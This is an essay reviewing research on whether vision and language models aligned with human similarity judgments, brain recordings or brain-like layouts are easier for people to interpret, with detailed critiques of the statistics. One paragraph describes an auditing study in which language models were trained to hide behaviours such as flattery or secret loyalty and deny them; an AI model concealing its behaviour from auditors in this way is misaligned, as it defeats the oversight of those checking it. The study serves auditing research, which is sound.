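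The program made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 models. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. During the training of one network, scores rose steeply at first and then declined as accuracy improved, possibly because more complex detectors replaced simple ones for things like colour. Replacing a layer's units with SAE features did not systematically change the scores.

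This score is a poor test of whether human-like models are easier to understand. A unit scores well if a program trained on people's similarity judgments rates the images that activate it as similar, so a model that groups images as people do has a built-in advantage.

### Passing by elimination

Participants can also choose correctly without understanding the unit. Colin and colleagues give an example in which the weakly activating images make it obvious that the unit does not detect corn. If one of the two new photographs shows corn, the participant can choose the other, even if the strongly activating images have nothing obvious in common.

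A control experiment published in May 2026 measured how much this helps. In trials for two of the nine models from the 2023 study, it replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images carry little or no information about what the unit detects, yet participants were right 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 (62 people, 2,480 trials) and 53.6 per cent for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (46 people, 1,840 trials). Both results were significantly above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

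| Model | Accuracy in the 2023 study | Accuracy with uninformative examples | Difference in points | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23.0 | 57.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26.4 | 56.9% |

ResNet-50 scored higher in the original test, but ViT-B/32 scored further above its own baseline, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. That reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points over its baseline and ViT-B/32 could gain 46.4, and as a share of the possible improvement the two are practically tied. Subtracting the baseline also assumes that people rely on elimination just as much when the examples are informative, which nobody has shown. The safer conclusion is that the original scores can't establish which model is easier to understand.

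The baselines differ by 6.4 points, more than twice the original gap between the two models. If a brain-like model beat an ordinary one by three or four points on this test, its weakly activating images might just have been easier to rule out. Researchers would need to measure a baseline for each model before calling one more readable. Colin and colleagues measured baselines for only two of the nine models, so the finding that scale brings no benefit is also less secure, because unequal baselines could hide real differences.

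The Machine Interpretability Score doesn't solve the problem, because its formula also rewards elimination by giving credit when the wrong photograph resembles the weakly activating examples. The score closely matches people's results, so it predicts how they do on the test, but this doesn't show that the test measures understanding.

### Shortcuts in tests of language models

Tests of language-model features have similar problems. In a common method called fuzzing, one language model writes a description of a feature, and another reads passages with some words marked and judges whether the marked words fit the description. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ordinary language models and on copies with random connection strengths. Features from the ordinary models and the random copies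 often got similar scores. Features from the random copies tended to respond to one or a few particular words, which are easy to describe but reveal nothing the model has learned.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the number of marked words in a test passage can reveal whether the passage activates a feature. In stored tests of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, passages that didn't activate a feature had an average of 3.6 marked words, compared with 1.9 in those that did. On 500 new features, a rule that only counted marks was right 90.2 per cent of the time, while language models that read the descriptions were right 84.4 per cent of the time. (Both figures give equal weight to the two kinds of passage.) A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a description is good, though Chen did not find that published rankings of features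 were wrong.

### Confidence and accuracy

To keep people from answering by elimination, Colin and colleagues asked them to point to a feature in a new image or describe it in words. Those who wrote descriptions also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Average confidence for the six models ranged only from 3.38 to 3.68. DINOv2 had the highest average, even though it came last or second to last on every measure of understanding.

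Across the six models, confidence had a correlation of 0.34 with how well the descriptions fitted the images and 0.30 with how well different people's descriptions agreed. With so few models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The results show that an inspector's sense of understanding is a poor basis for choosing a model, though not that confident people are usually wrong. Researchers have treated DINOv2's features as a reference for interpretable representations.

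In Borowski and colleagues' experiment, people were more confident and more accurate with photographs than with synthetic images. They learned the right answer after every trial, which may have helped them judge how well they were doing. An auditor who describes a feature in a new model usually gets no such feedback.

### From single features to a whole model

Even if people understood every feature they were tested on, they would understand only part of the model. Colin and colleagues tested between 545 and 1,305 features per model, out of 7,680 in most cases. The SAEs that produced these features accounted for only 71 to 90 per cent of the variation in the layer's activity, so an auditor who understood every feature could still miss something the features don't capture.

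An auditor also has to work out which features matter. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit to them. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With conversation alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. Its best tool, which gave the model many varied pieces of text to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent, but SAE features helped little. Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use, because it seldom used the tools, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or couldn't turn it into a hypothesis.

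The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly weak model by late 2026, so a stronger agent might have got more from the same evidence. However, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used stronger agents and also found no benefit. These agents had to predict whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In one case, the language model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30.

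Descriptions of the active SAE features did not improve the agents' predictions, and neither did two other tools that translate a model's activity into words. Karvonen and colleagues note that similar tools had helped in earlier tests on models with implanted behaviours, so the result may not apply to every audit. The tools' outputs usually included both the concept the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never the connection between them. In the Gemma example, an inspector might correctly identify one feature for the word "max" and another for a range of numbers, and still not know that the first had caused the mistake.

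## Are models that judge similarity as people do easier to inspect?

The closest evidence comes from two experiments by Julien Colin and colleagues, which concern people's judgments of similarity rather than brain activity. In the first, tuning an image model to agree with those judgments made its features much easier for people to locate in new pictures. The second compared six models. Those that agreed with people about broad categories tended to be more readable, but agreement about fine visual detail made no clear difference. Six models is a very small sample, though, and some models may be more readable because their features cover smaller areas of a picture, not because the models are more human-like.

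### Fine-grained and coarse-grained judgments

Researchers often measure how closely a model's similarity judgments match people's with an odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. For a model, they calculate the similarity between each pair of representations and treat the picture outside the most similar pair as the model's choice. If the similarities are 0.7 for dog and cat, 0.4 for dog and truck, and 0.2 for cat and truck, the model's choice is the truck. The score is the share of triplets on which the model and the person agree. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) used this method and found that larger ImageNet classifiers were more accurate but not consistently better aligned with people.

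The choice of pictures affects what the task measures. The THINGS dataset contains 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. The researchers drew the triplets at random, so most combine very different things, such as a buffalo, a spider and some grass. These judgments are coarse-grained, meaning they depend on broad categories such as "animal". Guessing would match a third of the choices, and even a perfect model could match only about 67 per cent because people disagree.

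The NIGHTS dataset tests finer distinctions. Each of its roughly 20,000 triplets has a reference picture and two variations, made with an image generator, that differ in things like layout and pose. People choose the variation that looks more like the reference, so guessing is right half the time. *DreamSim*, which introduced the dataset, reports that people make these judgments almost automatically and agree on them.

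A third dataset, Levels, separates the two kinds of judgment. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues collected it from 473 people for *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025). Some triplets, called coarse-grained, show pictures from three different categories. Others show three pictures from one category, or two from one category and one from another. Image models did worst on the coarse-grained triplets. For example, one classifier represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

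### Tuning a model to people's judgments

Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, tuned several pretrained image models on human similarity judgments. *Beginning with You* (2025), which also trains a model on NIGHTS, gives a penalty for each triplet that amounts to

max(0, 0.05 − (d₋ − d₊))

Here d₊ is the distance in the model between the reference and the variation people chose, and d₋ is the distance between the reference and the variation they rejected. If d₊ is 0.30 and d₋ is 0.32, the penalty is 0.03. Training adjusts the model until the rejected variation is at least 0.05 farther from the reference than the chosen one. Sundaram and colleagues found that tuned models were better at many tasks, including counting objects and estimating depth.

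Coarse-grained tuning is harder because THINGS has so few pictures, so Muttenthaler and colleagues used a large model as a stand-in for people. They fitted a linear transformation that raised this model's agreement with the THINGS choices from 44.2 to 61.7 per cent. They sorted the ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters and drew 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the stand-in estimated how likely each pair was to be the most similar, and they trained other models to reproduce these probabilities. A second penalty limited how far these models' connection strengths moved from their original values.

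This method, called AligNet, raised the models' agreement with people on the coarse-grained Levels triplets from 35–57 per cent to 66–69 per cent. Individual people agreed with the majority less often, 62 per cent of the time. The tuned models were also usually better at learning a category from a single example.

Muttenthaler and colleagues did not test whether people could understand the tuned models' features, although their article presents AligNet as a step towards more "interpretable" systems and Google DeepMind (2025) describes the aim as "more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems". Colin and colleagues point out that such work typically treats better prediction of human judgments as a substitute for that test.

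They trace the idea to a 2020 study by Martin Hebart and colleagues, who built a model directly from human judgments of similarity. Twenty people could give meaningful names to its dimensions, and people could judge where new pictures fell along them. But Hebart and colleagues had built those dimensions to explain human judgments. A tuned image model has thousands of features that it first learned for another purpose, so those may be harder to name.

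### One model before and after tuning

To directly test the effect of tuning, Colin and colleagues compared DINOv2 with a copy tuned on NIGHTS and with the newer DINOv3. They used an SAE to extract features from each model. For one photograph from each of 559 broad categories, they selected the three features that contributed most to classifying it. This gave 1,677 trials per model.

In each trial, participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that all strongly activated the feature, along with heatmaps marking where in the photographs it responded. They then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph, so they couldn't answer by elimination.

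The score depends on how strongly the feature responds at the clicked point compared with the rest of the picture. Let p be the share of pixels with a response no stronger than at that point, and let m be the same share for a pixel with the picture's average response. The score is

s = 0.5p/m if p is less than m, and
s = 0.5 + 0.5(p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

A click on a point with an average response scores 0.5, and a click on the strongest point scores 1. If the average response falls at the 70th percentile, a click at the 91st percentile scores 0.85 and one at the 35th scores 0.25. The table gives each model's median score as a percentage, based on 119 participants.

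| Model | Agreement with NIGHTS | ImageNet accuracy | Pointing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.8% | 84% | 71.2% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 83.9% | 78.1% |
| DINOv2 tuned on NIGHTS | 95.5% | 77% | 86.8% |

The tuned model scored significantly higher than the other two, while the difference between DINOv2 and DINOv3 was not significant. The improvement of nearly 16 points is large, and it is the best evidence so far that tuning can change readability, because the two versions of DINOv2 had the same design and original training.

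But tuning also reduced ImageNet accuracy by 7 points and changed the features. They covered smaller areas and depended less on the rest of the scene, and the synthetic images that activated them looked less rich. Tuning may have replaced complicated features with simpler ones instead of making the same features clearer. If so, inspecting the tuned copy would reveal little about the original model, and tuning would help an auditor only if the developer deployed the tuned copy.

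The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the human judgments. A good control would be another copy of DINOv2, tuned on the same pictures but with choices that didn't come from people. The AligNet experiments included a similar control, in which models learned from the stand-in before it was fitted to human judgments. In an earlier version of their article, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) report that this control raised one classifier's agreement with THINGS from 34.9 to 47.5 per cent. The full method raised it to 60.5 per cent, so about half of the improvement didn't require human judgments.

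### Six models compared

In the larger study, from May 2026, Colin and colleagues tested two ordinary classifiers, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, and four general-purpose models: DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. CLIP and SigLIP both learned to match pictures with text. They analyzed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

Some participants did the pointing test. Others did a naming test, in which they saw the same clues, wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence. Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions for "fit" and "agreement". Fit is how well a description matched the parts of the nine photographs where the feature responded most, as measured by CLIP. Descriptions paired with the wrong feature had an average fit of 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were, as measured by a language model. The table shows the median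 pointing, fit and agreement scores and the average confidence.

| Model | Pointing | Fit | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3% | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0% | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0% | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6% | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7% | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4% | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four general-purpose models on pointing, fit and agreement. Higher accuracy on other tasks did not explain the gap, since readability had no statistically significant correlation with performance on classification, dividing a scene into labelled regions or grouping the parts of an object.

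The classifiers may have had an advantage, because the researchers chose features for their importance in sorting photographs into ImageNet categories, and the classifiers had learned from category labels chosen by people. Such labels are also a form of human guidance and may lead a model to organise its last layer around things people have names for.

The results also depend partly on the SAEs. When Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE on each model from a different random starting point, 84 per cent of DINOv2's features reappeared, but only about half of CLIP's and DINOv3's did. When they used only the features that reappeared, no model's pointing score changed by more than 3.3 points. The comparison between models is therefore fairly stable, but two auditors who trained their own SAEs on CLIP could get rather different features.

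The researchers compared these scores with several measures of alignment to see which kind of human-likeness was associated with readability. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) give the figures for THINGS and NIGHTS in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*

| Model | Pointing | Coarse-grained alignment (THINGS) | Fine-grained alignment (NIGHTS) |
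|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0% | 50.6% | 83.9% |
| ViT-S | 80.3% | 47.5% | 85.2% |
| CLIP | 79.7% | 50.7% | 83.5% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6% | 43.3% | 87.8% |
| SigLIP | 71.4% | 40.8% | 85.1% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0% | 41.9% | 86.8% |

Coarse-grained alignment correlated with both pointing (correlation 0.84, p = 0.036) and fit (0.85, p = 0.030). Fine-grained alignment did not predict pointing. Its correlation was −0.41 for NIGHTS and 0.20 for the fine-grained part of Levels, and neither was significant.

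Broad categories might matter more because they could make a model's features easier to recognise from examples. If a model groups lizards with other reptiles rather than with ferns of the same colour, people already have a name for what the examples share. Agreeing with people about which of two lizard pictures looks more like a third wouldn't make features much easier to recognise.

The study also measured whether models rely on the same parts of a picture as people do. Across the six models, this overlap was only weakly related to pointing (0.14), fit (0.21) and agreement between descriptions (0.30). Colin and colleagues suggest that a model can use the same region as a person and still represent what is there in a way people can't understand. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes a training method that Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced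 in 2022 to increase the overlap without losing accuracy. None of the six models had gone through this training, so the study doesn't show how it would affect readability.

### How strong is the coarse-grained result?

The study describes the correlation of 0.84 as a Spearman rank correlation, but the published figures show it is a Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves rather than their ranks. The squared differences between the models' ranks on the two measures add up to 8, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 8)/210 = 0.77. A correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it isn't significant by the usual standard of one in twenty.

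The relationship may still exist. With six models, tiny differences can have a large effect on a rank correlation. CLIP leads ViT-B by 0.1 points on THINGS, and if they changed places, the rank correlation would rise to 0.89. Rounding DINOv3's pointing score from 79.6 to 80, as one published table does, moves DINOv3 above CLIP and lowers the correlation to 0.60. The Pearson correlation is less sensitive to near ties, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.98. Without ViT-B, the Pearson correlation drops to 0.77 and is no longer significant.

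Another reason for caution is that the study tests 33 correlations, between 11 properties of the models and three measures of readability. If none of the properties mattered, one or two correlations would still be expected to pass the usual significance threshold by chance. After a strict correction for this, only the correlation between fit and the size of the area a feature covers would remain significant. That correction is probably too harsh because the measures overlap, and the coarse-grained part of Levels gave a similar but non-significant correlation with pointing (0.71). The study also appears to misreport the correlation between coarse-grained alignment and agreement between descriptions as 0.85, when the published scores give 0.58.

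A more serious problem is that another laboratory got very different alignment scores for models with the same names. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured agreement with THINGS before they tuned their models.

| Model | THINGS score in the six-model study | THINGS score before AligNet tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 50.6% | 34.9% |
| ViT-S | 47.5% | 39.3% |
| DINOv2 | 41.9% | 51.2% |
| SigLIP | 40.8% | 43.2% |

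The two sets of scores rank the models in nearly opposite order. With the scores in the last column, the correlation with pointing for these four models would be −0.89 instead of strongly positive. Four models are too few to show that alignment makes features harder to read, and the laboratories may have used different versions of the models or calculated similarity differently. But until someone explains the discrepancy, a developer can't rely on a THINGS score to choose a readable model.

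### Why did fine-grained tuning help?

The two studies seem to conflict. Tuning DINOv2 on fine-grained judgments made it more readable, but fine-grained alignment did not predict readability across the six models. This may be partly because the six models hardly differed in fine-grained alignment. Their NIGHTS scores ranged only from 83.5 to 87.8 per cent, whereas tuning raised DINOv2's score to 95.5.

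In the tuning study, an extra 8.7 points on NIGHTS came with an extra 15.6 points on the pointing test. At that rate, the six models' 4.3-point range on NIGHTS would produce a difference of about 8 points on the pointing test, roughly half the difference between the best and worst models. Other differences between the models could easily hide an effect of that size. The confidence interval for the correlation of −0.41 runs from about −0.92 to 0.60, so the six-model study can't rule out a moderate benefit.

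But range alone doesn't explain why ViT-B, an ordinary classifier, did so well. It scored 86.0 per cent on the pointing test, almost the same as the tuned DINOv2's 86.8, although its NIGHTS score was only 83.9. The two studies had different participants but used the same task and scoring. A model can therefore be about as readable as the tuned one without unusually good fine-grained alignment.

What the more readable models may share is locality, meaning that each feature responds in a small part of the picture. Colin and colleagues measured it from the heatmaps with a formula called Hoyer sparsity:

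H = (√n − Σx/√Σx²)/(√n − 1)

Here n is the number of pixels and x is the response strength at each one. In a picture of four pixels, equal responses everywhere give H = 0, equal responses at two pixels give 0.59, and a response at only one pixel gives 1. Locality correlated at 0.91 with pointing, 0.99 with fit and 0.82 with agreement between descriptions. It predicted readability better than any other property they emphasised.

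Locality might also explain the effect of tuning. To predict which variation people will choose, a model may need to concentrate on the main object and ignore much of the background. The MIT thesis *Learning New Dimensions of Human Visual Similarity using Synthetic Data* found that DreamSim, the similarity program trained on these judgments, "focuses heavily on foreground objects". A model tuned the same way could develop compact features, which people would find easier to recognise even if the model's wider organisation were no more human-like.

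DINOv3 offers some support for this explanation. Its training explicitly encourages local features, and in the six-model study it scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on the pointing test, although its ImageNet accuracy was almost the same and its NIGHTS score was only one point higher. However, the researchers in the tuning study judged the locality of the tuned features by looking at examples rather than measuring it. Colin and colleagues also acknowledge that locality and coarse-grained alignment may be correlated, and six models aren't enough to separate them. If locality is the main cause, developers could train for it directly, without human judgments or the brain recordings that other researchers have used for tuning.

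### Does the pointing test favour local features?

Locality might predict pointing scores simply because small features are easier to point to. The scoring formula doesn't favour them when people guess. Random clicks score 0.75 − 0.5m on average, where m is again the percentile of the average response. If a feature responds fairly evenly across half the picture, m is about 0.5 and random clicks average 0.5. If the response is concentrated in a small area, m might be 0.8, and random clicks average only 0.35.

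The situation reverses when people know what the feature is. Suppose one feature responds to grass, which fills half of a photograph, and another responds to a dog's head, which fills a tenth. A participant who understands both features equally well clicks somewhere on the grass in one trial and somewhere on the head in the other. With the same values of m, these clicks average 0.75 for the grass and 0.875 for the head. The smaller feature therefore scores 12.5 points more, which is nearly as much as the improvement from tuning DINOv2.

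People may also tend to click on the main object when they have no better idea. This would raise scores for features that respond to foreground objects, so the tuned model could score higher without people understanding it any better. Researchers could check this by asking people to click without seeing the clues and comparing their scores for each model.

The naming test provides a partial answer, because participants could describe a feature such as "underwater scene" without choosing a point. The more local models did better on this test too. The main measure of fit used small crops around each feature's strongest response, which could put whole-scene features at a disadvantage, but using full photographs gave nearly the same ranking. Agreement between descriptions is the fairest of the three measures to whole-scene features, since it compares the descriptions only with one another. It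 also had the weakest link to locality (0.82, p = 0.048). However, participants saw the same heatmaps, so a compact bright area may have made it easier for them to settle on the same description.

This matters for audits because some faults involve the background. To check whether a classifier identifies cows by the surrounding grass, an auditor needs to understand a feature that may cover most of the picture. A model with only compact features could score well on the pointing test and still give the auditor little help in checking for this fault.

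Existing models would allow a better test. The AligNet models are public, and people could do the pointing and naming tests on each one before and after coarse-grained tuning. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) provides another set, trained without similarity judgments. Its networks learned to sort ImageNet photographs into between 2 and 64 broad groups, and they matched human similarity judgments better than any other network in the comparison. If broad human-like organisation makes features readable, both sets should do better than their ordinary counterparts, even when researchers compare only features that cover areas of similar size.

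## Does training on brain data, or building a model like a brain, make it easier to inspect?

Besides using people's similarity judgments, developers can train a model on brain recordings or arrange its units like neurons in the brain. Training on recordings has made image models only slightly more brain-like. One student project also measured readability with an automatic score, which improved slightly, but a loss of accuracy could explain the improvement. Brain-like layouts help an inspector see where related units are, but not what each unit means. The most readable networks were ones that researchers had shrunk until they could follow the steps, and small size probably mattered more than similarity to the brain.

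### Training on brain recordings

Neural fine-tuning changes the model itself, whereas measuring neural predictivity only fits regression weights to a fixed model. Gokce and colleagues fitted regression weights to trained image classifiers and then froze those weights, so the predictions could improve only if the classifiers' own connection strengths changed.

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. Here it has two parts:

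L = λ₁L_image + λ₂L_brain

L_image measures mistakes on ImageNet photographs, and L_brain measures the squared differences between predicted and recorded brain responses. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two terms in the total that training minimises. Without L_image, the network could lose its ability to classify images as it learned to predict brain responses. Gokce and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.1 and λ₂ to 100, so a change that lowers L_brain by 0.002 and raises L_image by 1 lowers the total by 0.1.

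This loss does not reward a unit for having a single meaning, so if tuning makes a model more readable, that is a side effect. A predicted voxel response is a weighted sum of many units, so ten units that each mix several meanings are as good as one unit with a single meaning if they add up to the right value.

Gokce and colleagues tested whether brain data could raise scores beyond the plateau of ordinary training. The small rise mentioned earlier, from 0.529 to 0.535, was for ViT-S, a small vision transformer, and closed about 1 per cent of the remaining gap to a perfect score. Scores rose with more brain data and showed no sign of levelling off. The table shows the four largest improvements, averaged over models tuned on different datasets.

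| Recordings used for testing | Score after tuning on 1% of the brain data | Score after tuning on all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, older set from 2 monkeys | 0.714 | 0.724 |
| fMRI, Natural Scenes Dataset | 0.693 | 0.700 |
| MEG, THINGS dataset | 0.454 | 0.461 |
| EEG, second THINGS dataset | 0.448 | 0.455 |

Tuning on one dataset usually improved predictions of the others too. The average gain was 0.011 on the dataset used for tuning, 0.006 on other datasets of the same type (such as fMRI) and 0.005 on other types of recording. The networks therefore seem to have learned something general about visual responses, not just the quirks of one scanner. Gokce and colleagues also paired each picture with the brain's response to a different picture. Networks tuned on these mismatched pairs had lower scores, even on datasets not used for tuning.

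All five networks became less accurate as a result. ViT-S went from classifying 78.3 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly to 76.9 per cent. Training with five times as many passes through the data and a learning rate 50 times higher didn't solve the problem, and the average brain score fell by 0.058.

The results depend on both the type of network and the brain area. ViT-S usually gained the most, while two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-S, hardly improved and often got worse. Recordings from later visual areas helped more than those from early ones. Mulrooney and Brockmeier (2024), in *Contrastive Learning to Fine-tune Feature Extraction Models for the Visual Cortex*, had more success with early areas. They trained a separate copy of AlexNet for each person and brain region to match photographs with the fMRI responses they had evoked. The tuned copies predicted early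 visual areas better than the original did, but they were worse at three image classification tasks, especially after tuning on early areas. Those areas respond mainly to edges and simple patterns, so a network that becomes more like them may lose some of the information it needs to tell a cat from a dog.

### A small test of readability

In *Towards Behavioral-Alignment via Representation Alignment*, Pogoncheff (2024) directly tested whether tuning on brain data makes features more interpretable. The work was a four-week project for an AI alignment course and a runner-up for the course's interpretability prize, according to *Can Neural Encoding Strategies in Humans be Useful for AI Alignment?* (2024).

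Pogoncheff trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories. Pogoncheff then trained a copy of the network to predict fMRI responses in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, from activity in the copy's last feature layer. To limit forgetting, the training also pushed the copy's answers toward the original's.

Readability was scored automatically with LPIPS, a program that approximates human judgments of visual similarity. For each unit, LPIPS measured how different the pictures that activated it most looked from one another. The unit's score is the average difference between pairs of pictures. With three pictures, if the three pairs differ by 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, the score is 0.35. A lower score indicates a more readable unit, because pictures that look alike are more likely to share something a person can name.

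| Network | Average difference between a unit's top pictures | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.354 | 93.3% |
| Tuned on V4 | 0.322 | 87.4% |

The difference between the two networks is real but modest. Scores varied widely within each network, with standard deviations of 0.050 and 0.040. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random unit from the tuned network would have a better score than a random unit from the original about 69 per cent of the time.

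The brain data may not have caused the improvement. The network's error rate rose from 6.7 to 12.6 per cent, and in the comparison of 835 models described earlier, less accurate classifiers tended to score better on a similar automatic measure, so the loss of accuracy alone might have improved the score. V4 is also an odd target for a network's last layer, which normally represents whole objects. If tuning replaced object detectors with detectors for colours or simple shapes, the top pictures would look more alike even though the network had become less capable.

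The results table doesn't show how well either network predicted V4, so the tuned one may not have been much more brain-like. In experiments by Gokce and colleagues, ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family, gained little from tuning. The difference in readability was statistically significant, but the test compared units from a single pair of networks, and another pair with different random starting points might give a different result. Pogoncheff acknowledges that the finding could be luck, with one network trained on "a toy task".

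### What a better test would need

A better test of the units or SAE features would use human participants. LPIPS measures how alike a unit's top pictures look, but not whether anyone can predict what else will activate the unit. The pointing and naming tests that Colin and colleagues used on other image models would work here too.

The test would also need a copy tuned on shuffled brain data. Suppose people score 70 per cent on the original network, 78 per cent on the copy tuned on real recordings and 77 per cent on the shuffled copy. Seven of the eight points gained would then not depend on how the brain responds to particular pictures. They might come from the extra training, or from the damage it did to the network.

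Researchers could also compare the brain-tuned network with an ordinary one of the same accuracy, which they could get by stopping the original's training early. If people understood the ordinary network's features just as well, a developer could get the same readability without brain scans. The researchers should train each version from several random starting points and confirm on new brain recordings that the brain-tuned copies are more brain-like.

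Gokce and colleagues have published their code, and their experiments already include shuffled data and measurements of accuracy, so a test of readability would mainly need to add human participants. But their average improvement in brain score was only about 0.006, which might be too small to have a visible effect even if readability does increase with brain similarity. A null result would show that this kind of tuning doesn't help, but it wouldn't rule out a benefit from much larger changes.

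### Arranging units on a map

Neighbouring neurons in the brain tend to respond to similar things. For example, visual cortex has patches for faces, bodies and scenes. In an ordinary network, the order of units within a layer is usually arbitrary, so unit 12 may have no more in common with unit 13 than with unit 700. Topographic models give each unit a position on a grid and make neighbours respond alike.

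Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, built a small language model with 784 units in each layer, enough to fill a 28-by-28 grid. They added a spatial term to the usual loss for predicting the next word:

S = ½(1 − corr(r, d))

Here r lists the correlation between the activities of each pair of units, and d lists the inverse of the distance between them, which is 1 for neighbours and ½ for units twice as far apart. S is near 0 if nearby units behave alike and distant ones don't, and near 1 if distant units behave alike and nearby ones don't. To save time, Rathi and colleagues calculated S for only five small neighbourhoods per layer at each training step.

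Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between units A and B, 0.6 between B and C, and 0.1 between A and C. If the units sit in a row in the order A, B, C, S is 0.02, but if the order is A, C, B, S is 0.86. The positions stay fixed during training, so the network can reduce S only by changing how its units respond.

The example also shows why a map has limited value. Swapping B and C changes S a lot but doesn't change what any unit responds to. Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025) point out in *TopoNets* that researchers can also rearrange the units of a finished network into a map without changing its representations. An inspector who only wants a map therefore doesn't need a network trained to be brain-like.

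Deb and colleagues used a different method to create maps during training. They laid out a layer's connection strengths on a grid, blurred the grid like a photograph, and penalised the network for differing from the blurred version. In their image networks, the regions for faces and bodies largely overlapped, while scenes had a separate region, as in the brain.

In TopoLM, units that prefer verbs and units that prefer nouns form separate patches. Rathi and colleagues measured this with Moran's I, which is 1 when neighbours match perfectly and about 0 when the arrangement is random. Moran's I was 0.96 for human fMRI data, 0.48 for TopoLM and 0.11 for an ordinary model with the same design. Some of the difference between TopoLM and the brain may come from the scanner, which blurs together signals from neighbouring neurons. Imitating that blur raised TopoLM's score to 0.81, but it also raised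 the ordinary model's score to 0.60.

Such patches could speed up a search. After finding one unit that responds to nouns, an inspector would know where to look for more, and could switch off the whole patch to see what changes.

### Maps without labels

A tidy map can also suggest an organisation that isn't there. *Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) produced maps without an additional loss by restricting some of a language model's internal connections to nearby units. When Rathi and colleagues compared the model's responses to nouns and verbs, the map looked strongly clustered, with a Moran's I of 0.66. Yet only about 11 per cent of the units had a statistically significant preference for either, and with a second set of words, none did. The clustering came from how the model was connected, and an inspector could easily have mistaken it for a noun region.

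Binhuraib and colleagues tested their model with eight sets of sentences. Its maps showed clear differences between living and non-living things, concrete and abstract meanings, and visual and motor meanings, but only weak differences for grammar. Even where these differences were clear, the overall pattern of activity was nearly the same for both kinds of sentence, as it is in ordinary language models. Units still helped represent several concepts.

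They concede that the dimensions that organise both their model and the human language network were "not easily interpreted". Even a perfect copy of the brain's layout would therefore give an inspector a map that nobody can fully label. They suggest that methods for extracting features with a single meaning, such as SAEs, might make the maps easier to interpret. Reading the maps would then depend on the same tools that inspectors already use on ordinary models.

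A brain-like layout doesn't raise brain scores either. TopoLM scored 0.78 on Brain-Score's language tests, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary model. It was slightly worse on a test of grammar (0.71 against 0.76) but better on a collection of other language tasks (0.68 against 0.65). Topoformer's match with brain recordings did not depend on its topography. A developer could therefore make a model's layout more brain-like without making its representations more brain-like.

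Deb and colleagues conclude that topography can improve interpretability, but their main experiments measured accuracy, efficiency, brain fit and the maps themselves, not how well people understood the units. One of their findings might even count against it. Their topographic networks had lower effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which a layer's activity varies:

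D = (Σλ)²/Σλ²

Each λ is the amount of variation along one of the layer's main directions. Four equal values give D = 4, while values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.9. A lower D could mean that an inspector has fewer things to examine. But if the network represents as many features as before, it has to fit them into fewer effective dimensions, which would make superposition worse.

### Shrinking a model of V4

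A more successful approach took a large network that predicted brain responses well and made the network much smaller. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023), in *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, recorded from V4 in three monkeys over 44 sessions, each with about 50 neurons and 2,000 pictures. They fed the pictures through part of ResNet50, an ordinary classifier, and trained a group of additional networks to predict the neurons' responses from its activity.

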